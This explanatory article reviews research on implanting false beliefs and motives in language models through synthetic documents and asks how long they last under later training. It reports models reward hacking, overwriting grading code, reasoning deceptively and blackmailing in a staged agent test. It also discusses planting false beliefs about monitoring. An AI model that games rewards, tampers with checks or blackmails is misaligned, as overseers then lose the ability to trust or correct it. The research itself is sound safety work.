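# Do beliefs implanted in language models last? Later training, contrary evidence and reasoning

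## What is an implanted belief, and how would one tell that it has lasted?

A large language model gets most of its factual knowledge from its training data, and researchers can alter some of that knowledge by training the model on more text. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), one language model writes thousands of documents that all take a chosen claim for granted, and another model trains on them much as it did on web pages. When this works, the second model asserts the claim and uses it in its answers, even if the claim is false. Such a claim is called an implanted belief, where "belief" refers to behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness.

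*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, April 2025) set out the method, mostly for safety uses. A developer could overwrite a model's knowledge of a hazardous subject with wrong answers, or give a distrusted model false beliefs about how it is monitored. Neither is much use if the belief disappears the next time the model is trained or the first time it reads a page that contradicts the belief.

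### One false claim, from description to trained model

Bakers normally use room-temperature butter in a cake and set the oven to 350°F. Wang and colleagues wanted a model to recommend frozen butter and 450°F. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, October 2025) used the same claim and added vinegar, boiling water and a quarter cup of vanilla extract to the batter.

The process begins with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and likely consequences. If the documents were based only on a sentence stating the claim, they could contradict each other on details it doesn't cover. Slocum and colleagues give the example of gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. The description would need to specify whether this changes the length of the Earth's year or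 something else keeps it the same.

A language model extracts a list of key facts from the description. For each fact, it lists types of document in which the fact might naturally appear, such as a textbook or a news article, then generates specific ideas for each type and writes whole documents from them. Finally, it criticises and rewrites each document. Wang and colleagues took most of this procedure from earlier safety projects and added the rewriting step, which at first seemed to matter a great deal. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so the rewriting was partly repairing that mistake. With the bug fixed, rewriting helps only modestly.

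The training recipe of Slocum and colleagues has become something of a standard. They generate about 40,000 documents per claim with the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaging some 500 tokens (word fragments) each, or 20 million tokens in total, for roughly $80. They mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages and train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available Meta model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the text. They use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves every original weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction BA, so that the model computes with W + BA. The matrices B and A are thin (rank 64 in this recipe), and deleting them restores the original model exactly.

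The trained model tends to mention the implanted subject in answers to distantly related questions unless the recipe includes two safeguards. These are the web pages and a short tag at the start of every synthetic document. The training loss skips the tag. The model still learns the document's content, but it learns to bring it up unprompted mainly after that tag.

The resulting model can use the number as well as repeat it. Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. That spending depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. In the example estimate they published, the model reasons from a temperature of 450°F.

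The number and variety of documents both contribute to this. In the same experiments, agreement with the false claim typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and agreement with the least plausible claims kept rising beyond that. When the total was held at 40,000 documents, generating them from more varied instructions made little difference to answers to direct questions but a large difference to answers to indirect ones, like the maintenance estimate. Consistency with the universe context also mattered much more than whether the documents looked realistic.

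Later experiments use very different amounts of training text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains on 10,000 documents per fact, in one pass, to produce 25 models that each hold one false belief. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) keeps the Llama model, the masked tag, the even mix with web text and the rank of 64, but trains on about 56,000 documents totalling some 200 million tokens, ten times as much text as in the cake recipe. It also implants a belief that is less like a fact, that exploiting flaws in a training task is compatible with good behaviour. Pooling durability results from such different implants requires some care.

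### Where the documents enter a model's training

Developers train an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict ordinary text and acquires most of its knowledge. Some developers then add mid-training, a further round on selected documents. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to requests. Preference training follows, using judgements about which of two answers is better. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers or actions, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

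SDF can be done before or after post-training. Slocum and colleagues apply it to a model that has already been through all of Meta's post-training. This is convenient because the model can answer questions as an assistant right after training on the documents, but it also makes the implanted belief the last thing the model learned. Their main experiments therefore measure how thoroughly the model has taken up the claim, but not whether the claim would survive further training. If the documents are added during mid-training instead, the post-training that follows tests whether the belief lasts. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compares beliefs implanted by these two routes and by a third, in which a weight update is learned on the pretrained model and then added to its post-trained version.

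What it means for an implanted belief to last depends on when in training it was implanted. Testing whether a belief survives post-training is a different experiment from testing whether it survives further fine-tuning of a finished assistant, and the amount and kind of later training can differ greatly between the two.

### Four classes of false claim

Slocum and colleagues sort their 24 false test claims into four classes by how much the model has already learned that counts against them. They separate claims about events by whether the events fall before or after the knowledge cutoff, the date when the model's training data end.

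| Class | Example of an implanted claim | What the model already has against it |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history, repeated throughout its training data |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that exposes the claim on inspection |
| Before-cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of the real event, but nothing about how the world works |
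| After-cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No contradicting training data |

The cake claim counts as egregious because recipes with the right temperature are everywhere in web text, although 450°F is not absurd in the way that an inverse cube law is. The frozen butter makes the claim even less plausible.

These classes are rules of thumb. Slocum and colleagues used a finer measure, the probabilities that the model gave to true and false answers in multiple-choice questions before it was trained on the documents. These probabilities predicted the success of implantation fairly well across the 24 claims (r² near 0.6 on most tests), and better than the same model's ratings of each claim's plausibility on a ten-point scale. When an egregious belief fades faster than a subtle one, part of the reason may be that it was weaker to begin with, so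 a fair comparison has to account for how strong each belief was at the start.

### How researchers test for a belief

Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a fact when it behaves consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts, though they concede that it is uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of their results, treats measurement as the field's core problem because a model has a collection of belief-like tendencies that may be inconsistent. A study's findings therefore depend a good deal on which questions the researchers ask the model.

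The simplest test is an open question, such as what temperature suits a cake. A second language model then judges whether the answer fits the false account or the true one. Multiple-choice questions need no judge. The version most relevant here offers the true answer and the implanted one, so a model with no knowledge of the subject would pick the implanted answer about half the time. Wang and colleagues also use questions with four options, some of which omit the true answer. Even untrained models score above 25% on those, since the phrasing of a question can give away the expected answer.

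A harder test gives the model both universe contexts, one true and one false, and has it choose which is more likely to describe the real world. Wang and colleagues call this Generative Distinguish, and Slocum and colleagues call it Context Comparison. The prompt includes the correct answer and indicates that one of the two accounts is wrong. Scores for implanted claims fall steadily as the claims become less plausible.

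Different tests can give conflicting results for the same model. After Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained on documents about inverse cube gravity, it used the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, but identified the inverse square law as true when shown both accounts side by side. Averaging these results to conclude that the model half believes the inverse cube law would be a mistake. A study of durability has to compare results on the same test before and after, because a model may still use an implanted belief to answer open questions when it no longer chooses that belief in a side-by-side comparison.

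Slocum and colleagues add tests of what they call belief depth. Indirect tasks such as the oven code show whether the model uses the claim. Other tests have the model criticise text containing the claim or defend it in a debate, and simple classifiers called probes check whether the model's internal activations represent the claim the way they represent true statements. Depth measured right after implantation gives some reason to hope that a belief will last, but does not show that it will.

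### A measure of retention

The belief rate is the share of test answers that agree with the implanted claim rather than with the truth. Comparing the belief rate before and after later training can give a misleading measure of whether the belief lasted, because that training may also change how a model without the implant answers the same questions.

The remedy is a control model, trained in the same way but without the documents that carry the claim. For example, *What happens when you train models on false facts* used three control datasets of 80,000 examples each, chosen for different levels of truthfulness, alongside the cake documents and two other false-fact sets. Many studies use the unedited model as the control instead, which takes less work but doesn't account for any effect of the extra training itself.

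With a control in hand, retention is

retention = (b₁ − c₁) / (b₀ − c₀)

where b is the belief rate of the implanted model, c is that of the control, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after the later training. Both models must receive the same later training. This is this reference's own yardstick, and published studies report their results in other ways. A value of 100% means that the whole implanted effect remains, and 0% means that the implanted model now answers like one that never saw the documents.

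Suppose that before later training, the cake model gives the 450°F answer 90% of the time and the control gives it 10% of the time, so the implant's effect is 80 points. After a round of instruction tuning, the cake model drops to 60%. If the control is still at 10%, the remaining effect is 50 points and retention is 50/80, or 62.5%. But suppose the same tuning has degraded the control's knowledge of baking, so that it gives the 450°F answer 30% of the time without having been trained on any documents supporting it. The remaining effect is then 30 points and retention is 37.5%. The cake model's scores are the same in both cases, so anyone who looked only at them would report that two thirds of the belief had survived (60/90), which is too high in the first case and far too high in the second.

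The subtraction assumes that, apart from any effect on the implant, later training changes both models' scores by about the same number of points. This may not hold near 0% or 100%, since a score already at 100% cannot rise.

After-cutoff claims are also difficult to test because a model may find them likely before any implanting. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, the unedited Llama model already scored high on them. The researchers had chosen newsworthy true events, which tended to be surprising, so the false versions, in which little happened, seemed more likely. If the implanted model starts at 95% and the control at 80%, the implant adds only 15 points. A five-point drop in the implanted model, which could easily be noise in a small test, would then cut measured retention by a third.

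Missing answers can also distort the rate. On open-ended questions about events after the training cutoff, the implanted models declined to answer about 20% of the time and the unedited model about 50%, usually because the event came after its cutoff. The published scores count only answered questions. Post-training often changes how often a model declines, so a belief rate can change because the model is answering a different set of questions. A careful study would report the number of usable answers alongside the rate.

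### What might remove the belief

Later training may be unrelated to the claim. A developer might tune the cake model on programming tasks, or reward it for solving mathematics problems, without ever mentioning ovens. Any loss of the belief is then a side effect. But ordinary instruction data may well include a few cake recipes with the correct temperature. To measure forgetting alone, researchers have to search the later data for such examples and remove them.

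Corrective training deliberately contradicts the claim, for instance with documents in which 350°F is standard. The amount of correction matters as much as the outcome, because a belief that takes as many true documents to overturn as there were false ones is much more durable than one that takes a hundred.

The contradiction can also come while the model is in use. A user argues with it, a search tool returns a real recipe, or the model reasons at length about the question and finds a conflict with something else it has learned. Wang and colleagues expected that in realistic deployments, an agent on a long task might come across information that points to the truth, reason about it and drop the false belief. This doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts with the belief intact. The retention formula still applies if 0 and 1 stand for answers without and with the contradicting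 material. The control must be given that material too, because models without any implant also tend to follow text they are given.

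## Why can a model keep an implanted belief and stop acting on it?

Developers sometimes train a model on synthetic documents to change how it behaves. The documents describe an AI system that follows certain rules, and the developers hope the trained model will follow them too. But the model can end up stating the rules, and even endorsing them, while still making decisions that break them.

One reason is that such documents teach a fact about someone else. A model can store "AI dispatchers follow the charter" and answer questions from it, as it can with the baking temperature of a cake. To act on it, the model also has to notice that the rule applies to its current task, work out what the rule requires, and choose that answer over a more attractive one. Later training can disrupt any of these steps and leave the stored statement intact. So even if a plain factual belief survives post-training,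 a rule or a motive may not.

To separate knowing a rule from acting on it, researchers have to question the model about the rule and also give it decisions in which following the rule has a downside. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) did both in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They studied mid-training on documents about how an AI system should behave. Some developers use this method in the hope that later training will then generalise in the right direction.

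### The ship-dispatch task

The experiment uses an invented shipping business, so a model's existing knowledge is little help. An AI clerk receives a list of trading runs and the crews bidding for them, and assigns a crew to each run. Under the business's charter, a crew qualifies only if its skill rating is at least the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last run, then to the one with more deferrals that quarter, then to the one with the lower registry rank. The charter never mentions price. The rival motive, which the paper calls Coin, is to maximise profit by choosing the lowest total quote.

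One of the training examples concerns a five-day run with three sailors and a difficulty of 4. Of the five crews bidding, only Kest has the skill to qualify. Kest charges 40 coins to mobilise, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for its specialty, a total of 405. The next cheapest crew, Uvara, costs 510. A clerk would choose Kest whether it was following the charter or maximising profit, so its answer doesn't show which motive it has. If Uvara charged 35 coins to mobilise instead of 235, it would cost 310, and a clerk maximising profit would choose Uvara while one following the charter would still choose Kest. The experimenters could produce either kind of case by changing the prices.

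Baines and colleagues trained each model in three stages. In mid-training, they trained one version on about 47,000 documents (memos, incident reports, blog posts and other paperwork) in which AI dispatchers follow the charter, and another on a matching set in which the dispatchers maximise profit. Each set contained about 47.5 million tokens. Training made four passes through it, or 190 million tokens in total, mixed with an equal amount of general text. A control model was trained only on general text. All versions then went through the same instruction tuning, on 100 million tokens.

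In the third stage, the models learned the task itself from 8,192 examples of dispatch decisions. In the basic version, every example was ambiguous because the charter and profit led to the same answer. The researchers then tested the models on new cases where the two motives led to different answers.

The largest model tested was GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. After only ambiguous examples, the version trained on charter documents followed the charter in 90% of test cases, and the version trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew in 92%. The control followed the charter in 37% and chose the cheapest crew in 55%. So when the examples didn't favour either motive, the documents strongly influenced which one the model adopted.

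### The effect of 164 examples

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases where the motives conflicted and the recorded answer followed profit. The model trained on charter documents followed the charter in 13% of test cases, down from 90%. In the reverse experiment, 164 examples favouring the charter reduced how often the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

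The figure of 2% makes the opposing evidence seem weaker than it was. In the final stage, 8,028 of the mixed examples fit both policies equally well, and the 164 that bore on the choice of motive all favoured profit. A clerk that always followed the charter would therefore get 98% of the examples right, while one that always chose the cheapest crew would get all of them right. It is still striking that 164 direct examples could outweigh 190 million tokens of documents. Raising the amount to a billion tokens helped only slightly, with that model following the charter in 17% of cases after the same 164 examples.

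The model's shift to choosing mostly by price barely showed in conversation. Baines and colleagues compared the model that followed the charter in 13% of cases with the one that followed it in 90%. They gave both a multiple-choice quiz with 14 questions on each of the charter's seven clauses on choosing a crew. They also asked both models how they would pick a crew, and counted how many of the criteria each answer mentioned. Other questions set a rule against profit in everyday situations, such as when a fairness policy gives the next order to one supplier but another is cheaper. The two models scored nearly the same on all of these tests.

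A further test varied how much more the charter's choice cost. As the extra cost rose, the charter-trained model kept following the charter after ambiguous examples alone, but followed it much less often after the 164 profit examples. The model still seems to have some motive to follow the charter, which a large enough saving outweighs. But models were also worse at telling quotes apart when they were close, which may explain some of this pattern.

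It is also unclear how much of the failure comes from a lack of motivation. The researchers tested prompt reminders on Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model. Telling the model to act as an AI dispatcher, or to follow the charter by name, made no significant difference, and only writing out the charter's rules in full did. If the model had just lacked the motivation to follow the charter, a full list of rules might not have helped much either. Part of the problem may be that a model that can recite a rule when asked doesn't reliably retrieve and apply it in the middle of another task.

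### Comparing the results with the controls

The 13% and 46% figures look quite different when compared with the controls, which received the same examples in the final stage, although on their own they look like two cases of the same collapse.

| Model | Motive in the documents | Acts on it after ambiguous examples (control) | Acts on it after 2% opposing examples (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter | 90% (37%) | 13% (5%) |
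| GLM-4.5-Air | Profit | 92% (55%) | 46% (9%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | Charter | 75% (43%) | 5% (10%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | Profit | 84% (47%) | 17% (11%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | Charter | 65% (22%) | 9% (8%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | Profit | 81% (69%) | 26% (28%) |

For GLM-4.5-Air, the charter documents made a difference of 53 points after ambiguous examples and 8 points after opposing examples, a retention of about 15%. The profit documents made a difference of 37 points in both conditions, a retention of 100%. The two conditions are alternative versions of the final stage, so retention is only loosely a before-and-after comparison. Baines and colleagues describe the preference as reversing in both directions in their main text, but in their full results the profit-trained GLM model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's choice, 46% against 38%.

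The profit-trained Gemma models kept little or none of the effect, and the researchers identify the GLM result as the only case of significant resistance, so these results don't show that greed is easier to implant than fairness. Most figures in the table also come from a single training run each, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

The results show that whether the model still acts on the motive often enough to be useful is a separate question from whether the documents still make any difference. For the profit-trained GLM model, the documents clearly do still make a difference, even though its behaviour changed a great deal.

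In another version of the final stage, 80% of the examples were ambiguous, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. Both motives weakened, and most of the benefit of mid-training disappeared, even though the examples favoured neither motive overall.

### Rules without demonstrations

A model can also lose a taught rule without any opposing examples. Developers can't demonstrate every behaviour they want, so mid-training is most useful if it can cover situations that later training leaves out.

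To test this, Baines and colleagues used a final stage in which every example followed the charter, but two of its seven clauses, the limit of three runs a week and the tie-break on deferrals, never affected the answer. The documents had covered both. After this stage, GLM-4.5-Air applied these two clauses in 53% of test cases, compared with 19% for the control. Gemma 3 27B applied them in 37%, compared with 26% for the control. On the other five clauses, the control did as well as the charter-trained model, so the examples alone were enough to teach them.

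The kind of document also mattered. About half of the charter documents worked through a specific case, and the rest only described the practice. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for every clause with more description, Gemma 3 12B followed the charter 37% of the time after ambiguous examples, compared with 65% for the usual documents and 22% for the control. Much of what the model seemed to learn from description may therefore have come from the worked cases.

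The same paper reports a second experiment with a fictional programming language, Python 4. The documents describe rules such as ending every line with two semicolons and writing logical operators in capitals. The researchers fine-tuned the models on correct solutions that used four of the rules and never needed four others. They then tested each rule with problems written to require it. In the version of GLM-4.5-Air trained on the most documents, use of the four demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91% over 1,024 examples, while use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. In the smallest model, use of the other four fell from 48% to 9%.

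None of the fine-tuning examples broke those four rules. The models also solved more programming problems as fine-tuning went on, including problems whose reference solutions used the neglected rules, because they found solutions that didn't use those rules. The rising success rate was therefore not evidence that the models were following the rules.

### Reinforcement learning on the same task

For reinforcement learning (RL), the researchers needed a model that could already reason, so they used grafting. They trained the pretrained Gemma 4 26B on the documents and added the resulting weight update to Google's finished assistant. They then trained the combined model on ambiguous dispatch cases, either by imitation, as before, or by RL.

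With imitation, the charter graft followed the charter more often than its control did. The paper's text gives this gain as 34%, but its results table implies 20 points (40% against 20%). With RL and no written reasoning, the gain was only 8%, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew.

This happened even though the reward never favoured profit, since both motives led to the same answer in every training case. One possible explanation is that RL strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Before any training on the task, the charter graft chose the cheapest crew in 32% of test cases and the charter's choice in 26%, and many of its other answers were unreadable. RL may have amplified this slight preference for the cheapest crew, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

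When the model could reason before answering, the charter documents gave it a moderate advantage over the control, and RL then reduced that advantage slightly. In its written reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in mid-training, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

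RL can also make a model act on an implanted belief more often. In the Python 4 setting, a grafted model used almost none of the language's rules at first, but it used the undemonstrated ones more as RL went on. Their use levelled off at around 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

### Documents about reward hacking

An earlier experiment found a clearer case of an effect that seemed to vanish and then came back. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reported these preliminary results from Anthropic in January 2025. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as altering a test so that a faulty program passes. The researchers wrote one set of documents in which Anthropic's model Claude always does this when it can, and another in which it never does. The first set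 had 149.9 million tokens and the second had 92.3 million. Training made three passes over each set. The documents discussed reward hacking without giving examples of it.

The models' behaviour shifted in the expected direction before any post-training. A pretrained version of Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, hacked 4.1% of test tasks before training on either set of documents. The rate was 7.2% after training on the documents in favour and 2.9% after training on the documents against. The difference in size between the two sets probably had little effect, since most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens. The model's private reasoning changed more than its actions did. Reasoning about how to maximise reward appeared in 0.1% of responses at first and in 4.5% after training on the documents in favour.

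Hu and colleagues then tried several kinds of post-training. RL that rewarded only the format of the answer left the effects in place, including rare attempts to overwrite the code that graded the model's programs (0.09% of cases, against 0.02% without the documents). More realistic post-training reduced those attempts to about zero. It also removed the increase in deceptive behaviour, except that deceptive reasoning stayed slightly higher after one form of RL (1.5% against 0.1%).

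Milder effects sometimes survived, more often after RL than after supervised training. Models trained on the documents against reward hacking still hacked less than the others after RL for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, but not after supervised training. The documents had no significant effect on flattery of users' political views after supervised training on Anthropic's production data. The researchers suggest that supervised training is more disruptive because its example answers come from outside the model, while RL uses answers the model produced itself. They applied each method separately to the pretrained model and expect that using one after the other, as developers normally do, would remove more of the effect.

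In the shipping experiment, by contrast, the taught motive was stronger after imitation than after RL. The two results may be compatible, because Baines and colleagues deliberately chose examples that fitted either motive, while ordinary assistant data probably contains many examples of honest work that count against reward hacking. What the training data favours may matter more than whether the training is supervised or RL.

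In their last experiment, Hu and colleagues tested whether an effect that had disappeared could return. They started with models that had been trained on the documents and then given supervised training for helpfulness, after which all of them reasoned very little about reward. They then trained these models with RL in a toy environment that rewarded both honest solutions and hacks. Reward hacking increased in every model, including those never trained on the documents in favour of it, but the models trained on those documents reasoned about maximising reward far more often than the rest. The supervised training had hidden this difference without removing it, and a new incentive made it visible again.

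That result is about the models' reasoning and doesn't show that the documents made them hack more in the toy environment. The experiment also didn't include a quiz on the documents' claims after post-training, so it gives only indirect evidence that the models still knew those claims.

### Constitutional training and blackmail

Cho, Tice and colleagues tested a more ambitious use of documents in *Constitutional midtraining* (2026). They trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on equal amounts of ordinary text and documents about a constitution, a statement of the principles an AI system should follow. They trained a control model on ordinary text only. One of their main tests was a staged scenario in which a model working as an agent had the chance to blackmail someone.

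They found that the constitution almost completely prevented blackmail before instruction tuning. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* re-examined the checkpoints they released from later training stages, using 400 samples per model.

| Stage | Blackmail rate with constitution documents | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 0% | 19% | 19 points |
| After instruction tuning | 31.5% | 37% | 5.5 points |
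| After RL | 32.5% | 45% | 12.5 points |

In absolute terms, most of the protection was gone. A model that blackmails in almost a third of trials isn't safe by any normal standard. But the control also got worse, and the gap between them shows that the documents still had some effect after RL. With 400 samples per model, the margin of error on each gap is about 7 points, so the gap after instruction tuning could be chance, but the gap after RL probably isn't. By the retention formula, about 29% of the effect remained after instruction tuning and 66% after RL. These percentages are rough because the first row of the table comes from a different team's evaluation.

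The researchers who re-examined the checkpoints also added the weight change produced by the constitution documents directly to the post-trained control models. Blackmail fell to 1.2% in the instruction-tuned model and to 0.2% in the one trained with RL. A post-trained model can therefore use what the documents taught, but the protection weakened when post-training came after the documents. The researchers did not train the grafted models further, so the low rates show how strong the effect is at first, not how long it would last.

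The blackmail rates measure only behaviour, but a smaller experiment in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* measured belief as well. The researchers mid-trained Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba, on documents about an AI system with a strong concern for animal welfare, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples of conversation, science and programming. Afterwards it gave a probability of around 95% that the organisations and other entities invented in the documents were real, compared with 53% for the control. A model trained on the documents after post-training gave an equally high probability. But that model showed more concern for animals, scoring 66 on a 100-point scale, compared with 46 for the model mid-trained on the documents and 29 for the control. The researchers don't report the behaviour score from before post-training, so it isn't certain that post-training weakened the behaviour.

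### Why do other studies find more lasting effects?

Several other studies from 2026 are more encouraging. *Alignment pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues) found that documents about AI behaviour can steer what a model later does. *Model Spec midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues) found that documents explaining a developer's intended values affect how a model generalises from later fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues) found that documents about a constitution improved behaviour in agent tasks unlike those in training, and that the improvement could persist through RL. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues) found that the effects tended to disappear when the model was trained in reasoning.

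The most informative comparison is with Li and colleagues, because Baines and colleagues repeated parts of their work. In one experiment, the documents linked cream cheese either with affordability or with America, and the model then learned from examples to favour cream cheese. If the documents shape how the model interprets those examples, it should afterwards care more about affordability in general, or about America. The documents might also have that effect without any cream cheese examples, so the measure has to subtract it:

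interaction = (score with documents and examples − score with examples only) − (score with documents only − score with neither)

Across six models and two values, Baines and colleagues found a clearly positive interaction in six of the twelve cases, a marginal one in another, and none distinguishable from zero in the other five. The pattern was erratic. The effect for America was largest in Llama (+0.16), which showed none for affordability, and the effect for affordability was largest in Mistral Nemo (+0.20), which showed none for America. The effect Li and colleagues described does occur, then, but it is small and unreliable at this scale.

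The second repeated experiment is closer to the shipping task. Li and colleagues had reported that mid-training made a model resistant to fine-tuning examples that went against its intended values. Baines and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with Qwen2.5-32B and scored the model's misaligned actions from 0 to 1. With no opposing examples, the score was 0.06 for the model trained on the documents and 0.44 for the one that wasn't. With 2% opposing examples, the scores were 0.31 and 0.65. At 20%, the model trained on the documents reached 0.67, as high as before any training in those values.

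On the measure used here, the documents kept about 89% of their effect at 2% (a gap of 0.34 compared with 0.38), even though the model's behaviour became much worse. The original study's curve looked flatter partly because it began at about 0.50, already close to the level of a model without the training, so it had little room to rise. Another figure in the same study shows a starting point of 0.05, which matches the released models and the repeat experiment.

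Of several design differences that could explain why the effect held up better here than in most of the shipping results, the most plausible is the content of the remaining fine-tuning data. In the experiment on values, the other 98% of the examples supported what the documents taught, whereas in the shipping experiment the other examples were neutral, so none directly countered the 164 opposing ones. If so, documents work best as a supplement to post-training that already teaches the same thing, which is close to what Baines and colleagues conclude. The evenly split version of the shipping task fits this explanation less well, because many of its examples supported what the charter-trained model had been taught, yet the model still lost most of the benefit.

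Explanations within the examples may also help. *Teaching Claude why* found that examples explaining why a response is right work better than examples that only give the response. The answers in the shipping task were usually a single line naming a crew. Baines and colleagues added short phrases about following the charter to those answers and the results hardly changed, but these stock phrases were much less than explanations.

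The disagreement over RL is harder to resolve. The effect may have lasted at Anthropic because its RL rewarded the character that its documents described, and faded at OpenAI because its reasoning training mostly rewarded correct answers. This is a guess, and the companies' training data and methods differ in many other ways. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that frontier developers probably have more effective methods than the public ones used in their study, so their results may understate how long a well-taught motive can last.

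## How fast do fine-tuned facts fade during training on unrelated data?

The 164 opposing examples in the shipping experiment were directly about the motive that the documents had taught. Most later training is unrelated to the implanted claim, but it can still weaken the model's belief, for example when training the cake model on code weakens its belief in baking at 450°F.

### How unrelated training damages a fact

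A language model doesn't keep each fact in a slot of its own. Its answer about oven temperature depends on billions of weights, and so does its ability to write code. Each training step on code computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the error on that code fastest, and then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. To a first approximation, this changes the log probability of the answer "450°F" by

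change ≈ −η (g_fact · g_code)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, g_fact is the gradient of the answer's log probability, and g_code is the gradient of the error on the code. If the two gradients are at right angles, their product is zero and the step leaves the answer alone. Usually they overlap slightly, and the overlap can help or harm.

The later training data contains no text about baking to correct the harmful changes, so they can accumulate as the weights drift. Drift also tends to make the answer less likely, because training on the documents has just moved the weights to a point where the answer is very likely.

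A model's weights may still encode a claim after the belief rate falls. The usual question may no longer bring the claim out, for instance because the model has got used to a different kind of question. To test this, researchers can briefly retrain the model on questions about other facts. If its answers about the claim recover, the weights must still have encoded it, because the retraining contained no information about it.

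### A forgetting curve for invented facts

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how a model forgets facts it could have learned only from text they supplied. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. They then resumed pretraining OLMo, an open model whose training data and intermediate versions are public, and mixed the passages into its ordinary data.

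The model saw 40 of the passages ten times in identical form, another 40 ten times in different paraphrases, and another 40 only once. The repeats came 100 training steps apart, and each step covered about 4.2 million tokens. After these 1,000 steps, the researchers trained the model on ordinary text for another 1,500. Throughout, they tracked the log probability of the correct ending to three kinds of test sentence: sentences copied from the passage, rewordings of those sentences, and new sentences that required combining several facts.

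The log probability jumped each time the model saw a passage and then sank until the next time. To measure the sinking, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the gain that remained t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = (log probability at t − log probability before learning) / (log probability at peak − log probability before learning)

This resembles the retention formula used here, except that it compares the model with its own earlier state and not with a control. When they plotted R against the logarithm of t, the points fell close to a straight line, which they describe as

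ΔR ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁)

The paper calls this a power law, although a straight line against log t is logarithmic decay. It doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but only base 10 fits its other numbers. In that base, the constant a is the share of the original gain that the model loses each time the amount of further training grows tenfold.

The following values are for the 7-billion-parameter model, starting from a version trained on 500 billion tokens.

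| Passages | Test sentences | a | Further tokens until the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Copied | 0.25 | 105 billion |
| Identical | Reworded | 0.25 | 95 billion |
| Identical | Combining facts | 0.20 | 210 billion |
| Paraphrased | Copied | 0.21 | 230 billion |
| Paraphrased | Reworded | 0.23 | 87 billion |
| Paraphrased | Combining facts | 0.15 | 760 billion |

Synthetic documents most resemble the paraphrased passages, and a question to the model resembles a reworded sentence. For that combination, 87 billion tokens is about 21,000 steps. The fitted line therefore puts R at 0.23 × log₁₀(21,000/100), or 53%, after 100 steps, and at 30% after 1,000 steps. R would fall by another 23 percentage points between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The figures in the last column are all extrapolations, because the researchers followed the model for only about 6 billion tokens after the last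 passage.

Repeating facts in identical wording raised their log probability more than paraphrasing them did, but the gain also faded faster, and by the end both sets of facts had about the same log probability. Paraphrasing slowed the decay only modestly, and this advantage disappears in the runs with smaller batches described next. The ability to combine facts developed more slowly but generally also faded more slowly.

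Batch size, the amount of text used in each step, had a larger effect. When Chang and colleagues cut it to a sixteenth, complete loss for reworded sentences came after about 2.5 billion tokens instead of 87 billion. Most of this difference arises because smaller batches mean sixteen times as many steps for the same amount of text. The number of steps until complete loss fell only from about 21,000 to 9,400. The researchers also restarted the optimiser, the part of the training program that carries information from one step to the next, and this made the early steps unstable. A lower learning rate slowed forgetting, as one would expect if drift is the cause.

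The small-batch figures are more relevant because fine-tuning generally uses small batches. On that curve, an instruction-tuning stage of 100 million tokens, the amount used in the shipping experiment, would leave about 44% of the gain. Chang and colleagues measured log probabilities, not answers, so this doesn't mean the model would answer correctly 44% of the time. A strongly learned fact could lose more than half of its gain and still be the model's top choice.

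### When the answers disappear but the facts remain

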